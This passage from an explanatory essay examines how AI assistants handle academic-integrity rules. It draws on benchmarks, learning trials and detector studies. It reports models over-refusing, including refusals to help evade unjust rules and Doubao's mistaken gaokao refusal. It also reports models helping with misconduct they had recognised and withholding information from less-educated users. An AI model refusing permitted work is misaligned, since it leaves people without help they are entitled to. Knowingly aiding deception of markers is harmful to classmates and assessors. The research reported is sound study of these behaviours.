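Users can't easily forge operator instructions. But even a university's instructions won't normally include the rule for each assignment, unless the university connects the assistant to the website where lecturers post their briefs. The Singapore company can use its instructions to tell the model that most users are students, but not what their lecturers allow.

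Telling a model that it works in education doesn't make much difference by itself. In *EduZone*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a school student or teacher has an improper aim that they don't state openly. In a sample of 260 scenarios, models gave the improper help in 41.8% of cases. When the standing instructions described the model as an educational assistant, this fell only to 37.9%. Adding explicit safety instructions reduced it to 29.5%, and adding a list of specific risks reduced it to 23.0%. An operator that wants its assistant to respect lecturers' rules should therefore write that into the instructions instead of just calling it an educational assistant.

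Memory of earlier chats might contain the name of a course or a brief that the student uploaded last month. Reusing this information is risky because permission to use AI for a report in October doesn't cover an essay in November, students change courses, and people share accounts. Memory is more useful for asking a specific question, such as whether this essay is AI Minimal like the student's last one.

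### Language and location

An assistant that follows the rules of the user's country must first work out which country that is. The student from Chengdu wrote to the app in Chinese, so an assistant that went by language would have chosen China, although the essay was for a British university.

A student may write to an assistant in English only because the model is weak in their first language. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Access to Realized Affordances*, interviewed 42 undergraduates at three universities, one each in China, Japan and Mongolia. The students in Japan mostly used global AI systems in Japanese, while those in Mongolia more often switched to English or another language when the answers in Mongolian seemed worse.

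Language can be a better clue to the course. In *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025), a study of university students in China, one student reported using English with ChatGPT because core computer science courses and their assignments were in English. But a course taught in English could be in Beijing, Singapore or Manchester. For the student from Chengdu, the language of the requested essay is more informative than the language of the request, though it still doesn't identify the country.

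A user's language can also suggest a different country from their location. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,845 conversations with users whose connection data placed them in Australia, and found substantial use of languages other than English. These users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access, so they may not be typical of Australians. Translation was also the most common specific task, which could account for some of the other languages. Even so, an assistant that guessed these users' country from their language would sometimes have been wrong.

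Location data can be wrong because a virtual private network can make a device appear to be somewhere else, and even accurate data doesn't show where a distance learner's university is. Location matters when a law applies to everyone in a country, but inferring an assessor's rule from it leads to errors like Doubao's mistaken refusal during the gaokao.

### Recognising misconduct and helping anyway

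The most detailed tests of how models handle integrity rules concern research, not coursework. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) contains 270 scenarios on subjects such as fabricated data, plagiarism and peer review. Each scenario has five versions. Four ask for help with misconduct, some more openly than others, and the fifth asks for legitimate help in the same situation. The researchers gave all 1,350 requests to 16 models released between 2024 and 2026 by six companies. Another model judged whether each answer was a refusal, and its judgements agreed closely with those of human annotators.

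On average, the models refused 79.4% of the requests that stated the misconduct most openly, 55.5% and 45.4% of the two versions in between, and 28.3% of those that stated it least openly. Newer models usually refused more than older ones from the same company, but they too refused less when the misconduct was less open. The models also refused less often for plagiarism and fabrication than for violations involving human and animal subjects.

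Models seem able to recognise misconduct even when the user doesn't spell it out, but they often don't refuse to help with it. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) asked eight models whether carrying out various requests would involve misconduct, and separately asked them to carry out the same requests. The models recognised 92% of the misconduct requests, including 91% of those least open about the misconduct, but refused only about a third of that least open group.

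The 92% overstates how well the models could identify misconduct, because they also labelled about a quarter of the legitimate requests as misconduct. The models judged and answered requests in separate conversations, so they may not have considered the ethics of a request while answering it. Results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% of the misconduct requests it had recognised, while GPT-4o, a much older model, helped with 72.5%.

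Meguimtsop and Acuna then tried two kinds of standing instructions. One told the model to assess whether a request would assist misconduct before answering it. The other listed ten principles of responsible research and told the model not to help anyone violate them.

| Standing instructions | Misconduct requests refused | Least open misconduct requests refused | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
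| None | 58% | 33% | 2% |
| Assess the request first | 87% | 76% | 6% |
| Ten principles | 86% | 71% | 4% |

Giving the models a list of norms didn't help them recognise more of the misconduct, so the ten principles probably reminded them of what they already knew. The results are encouraging for operators, because a short instruction prevented a lot of improper help and caused few extra refusals of legitimate requests. But the gains varied by model. The instruction to assess requests first raised DeepSeek-V3.2's refusal rate for the least open requests from 8.5% to 86%, but Llama 4 Maverick's rose only from 5.6% to 31.1%.

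It isn't clear how far these results apply to coursework. Inventing data is wrong at every university, so a model can recognise it without knowing where the researcher works. But whether a student may have an essay polished depends on the course, and the request looks the same either way. A reminder to follow the assessor's rules would help only if the assistant had those rules or asked for them.

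EduZone comes closer to coursework because it simulates school students. When a simulated student wanted help with academic misconduct, the ten models gave it in 80.3% of cases, sometimes with a warning, and refused outright in about 1%. But Park and colleagues told the model that wrote the requests not to make the student's aim too obvious, so many of the requests could have come from an honest student. The high figure may therefore mainly reflect how hard it is to tell a request's purpose from the request itself. *EduGuardBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test of 14 models, also found that models were more likely to give improper help with academic misconduct than with the other kinds of harm it tested.

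#### Rules that don't deserve to be followed

Models also make the opposite mistake. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) presents 1,290 cases in which a user openly asks for help getting around a rule. The rule is fair in some cases, but in the rest it is unjust or absurd, comes from someone with no right to make it, or should have an exception for the user. The cases cover 19 kinds of authority, including schools, employers, landlords and governments.

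Across 18 configurations, models refused or deflected 75.4% of requests to evade rules that didn't deserve to be followed. They did so in 59.6% of cases even when helping required no dangerous knowledge. They did distinguish somewhat between bad rules and fair ones, since they helped with only 4.2% of requests to evade fair rules. But a model that helped more wasn't necessarily better at making this distinction. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of requests to evade bad rules and 33.5% of requests to evade fair ones.

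This matters for the layered view, which lets the assistant ignore an assessor's rule that falls below the common minimum. Suppose that, after the deadline, a lecturer bans AI and a student asks for help getting round the ban. Judging by these results, many models would probably enforce it. Pattison and colleagues tested only obviously bad rules, so models might do worse on borderline ones.

*SciIntBench* and *Blind Refusal* seem to show the same pattern. Models are likely to refuse when a request openly involves breaking a rule, even a bad one, but less likely to refuse when it would break a good rule that the user doesn't mention. An assistant with both tendencies would be hardest on students who are open about breaking a rule.

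### Does the student's country change the answer?

No published test appears to give models the same coursework request and vary only the student's country or language. EduGuardBench has English and Chinese versions, but a translated test doesn't by itself show whether a model applies different integrity rules to Chinese and British students. EduZone is based on US school curricula. Park and colleagues acknowledge that policies on AI vary between countries, and recommend adding each country's policies to future versions.

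A suitable test would independently vary where the student seems to come from and whether the assignment brief allows, forbids or doesn't mention the help requested. If the model followed the assessor's rules, its answers would change with the brief but not with the student's apparent nationality. If it relied on assumptions about countries, its answers would differ most between nationalities when the brief didn't mention the help.

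Until someone runs such a test, the closest evidence comes from other kinds of request. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) had models choose which of two people should receive academic help, such as a paywalled article or an unpublished dataset, with one person from a richer region of the world and one from a poorer region. GPT, Gemma and Llama always chose somebody, and Gemini almost always did. Claude declined in 3.3% of its responses, typically because choosing by nationality alone would be discrimination. It declined more often when the person from the richer region was listed first (5.7%) than when that person was listed second (1.0%).

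Older studies suggest that a user's background can affect a model's help even when nobody asks the model to consider it. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), models performed worse for users with less education or weaker English, and Claude withheld information more often from less educated users. Those models are now old. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) is more reassuring, finding that when models refused harmful requests, they generally explained why or offered legal alternatives in every language tested. Neither study involved academic integrity rules.

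#### Steering a model to a culture

An operator could tell a model to apply a particular country's norms, such as Nepal's. This is steerable pluralism with culture as the attribute the operator chooses, and it works only if the model can represent that culture accurately.

Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026), in *NepPlural*, tested this with views on migration, a contentious subject in Nepal. They described each persona by its stance on migration, main motive, values and emotional tone. Human judges found that three leading models successfully adopted a single trait 59% to 77% of the time but a full persona only 33% of the time. The researchers detected no difference between personas closer to Western values and more collectivist Nepali ones, although the test may have been too small to find one.

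The lower score for full personas is roughly what one would expect if errors accumulate. If a model gets each of four traits right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). A student's integrity rules also depend on several things, including the university, the subject and the assignment, so an assistant that is fairly good at guessing each one could still often get the combination wrong.

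Nyachhyon and colleagues also had models label the views on migration in 300 Nepali YouTube comments. Native speakers judged that 39% of the comments expressed no view, but the models assigned views to them when the instructions required a label for every comment. The models also agreed with one another more than the native speakers did, so their agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. Once the researchers allowed "no view" as an answer, the models identified most of the comments without a view, but they also wrongly gave that answer for 5% to 16% of the comments that did express one.

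Asking a model what Nepali universities think of proofreading could lead to the same error. There may be no national view to report, but a model that must answer may invent one. An operator could reduce the risk by letting the model answer "I don't know" and ask for the brief.

Steering a model by nationality can also introduce stereotypes. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) assigned models a nationality and asked what emotion a person would feel. The answers differed by region in ways the researchers thought could reinforce harmful stereotypes. The models also refused more often for some countries, including North Korea and Saudi Arabia, although the task was only to name an emotion. None of these studies measures how often models stereotype students' honesty, but they give operators little reason to trust a model's account of a country's academic customs.

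### Asking one question

Suppose an assistant has only the student's country to go on and must either help or refuse, though it often has options in between. Suppose also that wrongly helping a student is three times as bad as wrongly refusing one. The assistant should then refuse when the chance of a forbidden use exceeds 1/(1 + 3) = 25%, by the threshold formula used earlier for user deference, C/(C + H).

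Suppose 20% of the students who ask for a rewrite in country A are on courses that forbid it, compared with 30% in country B. Because of this ten-percentage-point difference, the assistant helps everyone in A and refuses everyone in B, including the 70% who were within their rules.

The table gives the downsides for 100 students from each country. Of these 200 students, 50 ask for help that their assessors forbid and 150 are within their rules. In the last three rows, the assistant asks every student whether the brief allows a rewrite and acts on the answer.

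| What the assistant does | Forbidden uses helped | Permitted uses refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps everyone | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Helps in A, refuses in B | 20 | 70 | 130 |
| Asks, and everyone answers truthfully | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, and half of those with a forbidden use lie | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Asks, and all of those with a forbidden use lie | 50 | 0 | 150 |

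Knowing the country reduces the total loss from 150 to 130. Asking the question reduces it to zero if everyone is truthful and to 75 if half the students with something to hide lie. Asking also avoids wrongly refusing honest students in B, who receive all the wrongful refusals under the country-based rule.

More generally, let f be the share of students with a forbidden use who falsely say that the brief allows it. The loss from asking is then 3 × 50 × f = 150f, which is less than the 130 from going by country as long as f is below about 87%. In B alone, the loss is 90f from asking and 70 from refusing everyone, so asking is better if f is below about 78%. In A, the loss from asking is 60f, which is never more than the 60 from helping everyone. The student's country therefore becomes useful again only if more than three-quarters of the students with a forbidden use lie.

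The result holds even if the question takes time, annoys students, and is sometimes answered wrongly. Suppose the time and annoyance count as 0.05 per student, which adds 10 to the total. Suppose also that 10% of the students who are within their rules misread the brief and say that it forbids the rewrite, which adds 15 wrongful refusals. If half of the students who are outside their rules lie, the total is 75 + 10 + 15 = 100, still less than the 130 for the country-based rule.

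These figures are invented, and nobody knows how often students would lie to an assistant about a brief. The share who lie might also rise as students learn which answer gets them the rewrite. An assistant could make lying slightly harder by asking the student to paste the relevant line of the brief, but students could invent that too, and the request would inconvenience those who don't have the brief to hand. Using a student's answer to decide whether to refuse would also conflict with OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec.

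## Who is harmed, and how an assistant should respond

After asking about the brief, an assistant still has to decide how to respond, which depends on who would be worse off. If it writes an essay that the lecturer wanted the student to write, the student may learn less, classmates may look weaker by comparison, and the grade may mislead employers. If it refuses someone who was within the rules, that person loses help they were entitled to.

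Adults may choose to learn less, so harm to their own learning is mainly a reason to warn them or to offer to teach them instead of writing the essay. Harm to classmates or employers is a better reason to refuse.

### What students learn

The best-known experiment on AI help and learning took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes four 90-minute maths sessions with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students did practice exercises and then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

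The researchers varied only the practice stage. Some classes had just their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but came with the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
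|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with the classes that had no AI, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores. So the safeguards prevented the harm, but the students didn't learn more than they would have from a textbook.

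*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier draft by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports that GPT Base's instructions already told the model to act as a tutor. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the model's answer was right only about half the time. The researchers' analysis suggested that students did poorly on the exam mainly because they relied on the tool instead of working through the problems, and less because its answers were wrong. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which would make copying its answers more rewarding.

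Students didn't notice the effect. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. This is a problem for deferring to users, which assumes that students know what they give up when they ask for an answer.

#### Newer evidence

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5, with 354 people solving fraction problems. One group had the assistant for twelve problems and then lost it without warning, while the other worked alone throughout. On three further problems, the first group did worse and gave up more readily. Part of this may be a reaction to losing the tool suddenly, and a few minutes of fractions is very different from a university course.

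*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% for high-school students and barely changed for ten-year-olds.

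College students' odds of answering word problems correctly, relative to graph problems, then fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised ones. The 25% estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with a fall of between 2% and 44%, and the study wasn't a randomised experiment. But it is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the student population that would produce both results.

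Some experiments find that AI helps students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates at a US college had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without AI immediately afterwards. That is 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that difference could more easily be due to chance.

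Both groups spent about the same time on the task, so this experiment measures how much students learn per minute of study. It can't show what happens when students use AI to finish early, as the ALEKS users apparently did.

What students ask AI to do also matters. Those who had ChatGPT do the writing handed in much better essays, by 1.5 standard deviations, but had no advantage when they wrote without AI a week later. There were probably fewer than ten of these students, and they chose to work that way, so this result would be weak evidence on its own. But Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards using AI as a tutor, and in four of them this raised later test scores.

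How students use a model may matter more than how capable it is. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, though both are now far behind the best models.

### Classmates, employers and the public

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in a university course on mathematical proof, in which randomly chosen students got access to an AI chatbot and feedback tool earlier than their classmates. They scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the students who were still waiting, but no higher on a midterm exam that everyone took without AI.

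A gap of 2.56 points is small, and it does no harm if everyone may use the tool and the homework counts for little. It matters more if the lecturer has banned AI, marks on a curve and weights the homework heavily. The harm may be greater for essays. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the whole group with access to ChatGPT received essay ratings 0.34 standard deviations higher on the day. A student who obeyed a ban could therefore easily look like a weaker writer than a classmate who ignored it.

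For employers, the worry is that coursework marks no longer reflect what a graduate can do alone. *Argus* (2026) compared exam results with a score for how far each student's homework looked AI-written. In spring 2026 the correlation was about −0.52 for both midterms and −0.31 for the final exam, so students whose homework looked more AI-written tended to do worse. This may be because weaker students use AI more, not because using AI lowered their exam marks. An employer might not care about the cause, since the homework marks would be too high either way. But an employer who sees only a final grade based mostly on supervised exams is unlikely to be much misled.

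The risk to the public depends on the subject. If a student nurse has an assistant do a graded exercise on drug doses, a patient could eventually be harmed. The same help with an optional history essay is unlikely to endanger anyone. An assistant that can tell what the subject is has a reason to be more careful with the student nurse, for example by asking whether the exercise counts towards a qualification before solving it.

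### Students who are wrongly suspected

In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven AI detectors on essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL, an English test, and on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The detectors wrongly labelled more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated but almost none of the American ones, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that reprints the study. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, as *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recounts.

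The likely reason is that many detectors look for predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. Detectors could therefore flag students who worked alone and miss students who used AI.

Later evidence is mixed. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) says that Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers in its own tool only for texts under 300 words. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of original and professionally edited versions of academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, detectors wrongly flagged from 0% to 100% of the originals, depending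 on the detector. Professional editing raised one detector's error rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%.

Park, Jeong and Kim did not test native speakers' manuscripts, so their results don't show how much of the error is bias against second-language writers. They also used publicly available research tools, and some commercial detectors may be much better. Contractor and Reyes cite an evaluation in which Pangram, a commercial detector, made almost no errors. In their own experiment, Pangram flagged 6.6% of the text from students who weren't allowed to use AI, though some of those students may have used it anyway. It would be wrong to assume that every detector still has the faults Liang and colleagues found in 2023.

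Even a fairly accurate detector can wrongly flag many honest students. Suppose that AI wrote 40 of 400 essays, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 36 AI-written essays and 18 honest ones, so a third of the students it flags did nothing wrong. If it wrongly flags only 0.5% of honest essays, about two of the 38 flagged students are innocent. Those two will find it hard to defend themselves, because a detector gives only a verdict and a score, whereas plagiarism software can show the copied source.

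An assistant can make the same kind of mistake before anyone submits an essay if it treats a second-language writer's request for fluent English as a sign of cheating. Each refusal does less harm than a misconduct charge because the user can try another tool, but refusals could be far more common, and the user has nobody to appeal to. An assistant should therefore base a refusal on what the user has told it about the assignment, never on how well the user writes.

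### Five possible responses

| Response | Which view favours it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write or rewrite in full | User deference, or local rules if the operator wants it | The student may learn less, and if the assessor forbids it, others may suffer |
| Help, with a note about disclosure | A universal rule of disclosure, or user deference with a warning | A student who wants to hide the help can ignore the note |
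| Ask what the brief allows | The layered view | A delay for everyone, and some students will lie |
| Tutor instead of writing | A cautious universal standard, or local rules if the operator is a school | People with a good reason to want finished text don't get it |
| Refuse | A strict universal standard, the country's rules during a national exam, or the layered view once a student admits to a ban | Honest users lose help, and others can go to a different assistant |

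A note about disclosure is easy to add and useful for students who want to follow the rules but haven't thought about them. It doesn't help students learn, and people will stop reading the notes if the assistant adds one to every paragraph it edits. A note works best when the assistant has a particular reason to add it, such as a mention of a deadline or a module code.

When an assistant refuses a request, offering tutoring instead can be a real service. AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, a US test for admission to postgraduate courses, according to *StudentBench* (2026). In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, those who chatted with a Google model did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. Human tutors checked every message the model drafted but approved about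 three-quarters with at most a character or two changed.

But tutoring is the wrong default for many people. A teacher who wants a model answer doesn't need hints, and neither does a student whose university lets them dictate notes and have software write them up. Tutoring can also break the rules, since a lecturer who prohibits AI probably doesn't want a chatbot coaching the student through the essay paragraph by paragraph. For coursework, the assistant still needs to know what the assignment brief allows.

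Refusal protects classmates and employers only if the student doesn't get the essay elsewhere. Even when the assistant is right to refuse, as with someone who openly wants to deceive a marker, it can still offer other help. If the student from Chengdu says the essay is AI Prohibited, the assistant can leave the draft alone and offer to practise academic English on an unrelated topic, provided the lecturer's ban covers only the assignment.

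### Study modes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer a version of their assistant that tutors instead of answering. OpenAI's study mode is a set of standing instructions, written with teachers and other education specialists, for guiding students step by step and checking their understanding. Anthropic introduced its learning mode for universities and later added it to a menu for all users, as Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reported. Google calls its version Guided Learning.

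OpenAI has tested study mode in a randomised study of more than 300 college students. According to its *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), students with access scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than a control group that used ordinary online resources. In neuroscience, where technical problems had reduced some students' study time, there was no distinguishable difference between the groups.

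*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a larger trial of Guided Learning, with 1,763 pupils in 48 classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half of the classes used the feature in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Their pupils' scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than those of pupils in ordinary lessons. Only 2.1% of the model's messages gave a direct solution. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most, so the feature may have widened the gap between strong and weak pupils.

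Both trials compared a study mode with no AI, so they don't show that a study mode teaches better than an ordinary chatbot. In Sierra Leone, teachers also planned and led the lessons, so the result may be due as much to them as to the model. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a comparable trial. *TeachLM* (2025) reports that in informal tests, all three modes often gave away answers and missed the student's context, though the companies have since replaced the underlying models.

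A study mode that users switch on is compatible with user deference, because it helps students who want to learn and doesn't affect anyone else. A student who wants a finished essay can switch it off. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* describes a plan to train the same behaviour into the company's main models. That would reach more students, but also more people who don't want a tutor. A university that supplies its own assistant could instead keep the mode on for particular courses. In all these cases the model still lacks information about what a lecturer allows, so a study mode can help students learn but doesn't replace the assessor's rule.

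### Should the assistant enforce the rules?

Assessors, unlike an assistant, can move an assessment into a supervised room. The ALEKS records suggest that this works, because students' response times on word problems in supervised tests showed no change after ChatGPT's release. Supervision makes the mark more reliable, but it can't restore what students failed to learn while practising alone. It also doesn't suit every kind of work. Students can't complete a month-long research project in an exam hall, and second-language writers may do worse without time to revise.

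Assessors can also provide AI help they approve of. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), lecturers built tools for their own courses, such as coaches that ask questions, exam practice and simulated business clients. The trial covered 7,200 students and randomly assigned courses to start using the tools immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores on supervised exams by 0.32 standard deviations, or 0.26 when the analysis gave each course equal weight.

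Li, Bray and colleagues credit the lecturers' knowledge of their own students. That is plausible, but no group in the trial had a ready-made chatbot, so the trial can't show that the lecturers' designs were better than one. Most of the courses were also in applied technical subjects, where essays are probably less important. Still, the trial gives lecturers a reason to decide what AI should do on their courses as well as what it shouldn't.

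Others would rather not police AI use at all. In Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026), Maya Barzilai, who teaches at Barnard College in New York, called trying to prove that students had used AI "a losing battle." At the start of the semester, she and her students agreed on a policy that bans AI from homework but leaves room to discuss it as a study aid.

A lecturer who suspects a student and asks an AI for a verdict shouldn't act on that verdict alone. Under Anthropic's policy, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" a recommendation about academic misconduct before anyone uses it to implement a decision, and remains responsible for the result. The student must also know that AI was involved. Internal analysis that isn't the final recommendation is exempt, so asking Claude to list the differences between two drafts doesn't trigger the requirement.

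How much this protects a student depends on what the reviewer looks at. A reviewer might catch an AI's mistakes by reading earlier drafts and talking to the student, but can't catch them from the AI's verdict alone. The review rule doesn't cover Claude's refusals, since declining a request is not a finding of misconduct and leaves no mark on a student's record.

The reason for the rule suggests a limit on what an assistant should do with its suspicions. If a finding of misconduct requires a qualified person and a student who knows what is happening, an assistant shouldn't report a user to a university because a request looked dubious, and a tutoring company shouldn't have the model secretly rate its students' honesty. Anthropic separately prohibits using its models to score people's trustworthiness without telling them or getting their consent.

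Anthropic can warn or suspend users who break its policy, including its clause against submitting AI-assisted work without permission. To apply that clause fairly, it would need to know what the lecturer allowed and what the student handed in, and it normally knows neither. The university can find out much more easily.

The assistant can still help honest students show what they did. If the student from Chengdu is allowed to have errors corrected, the assistant could list the corrections it made. The student could submit that list with the declaration that the University of Manchester asks for, and it would be useful evidence if a detector later flagged the essay.
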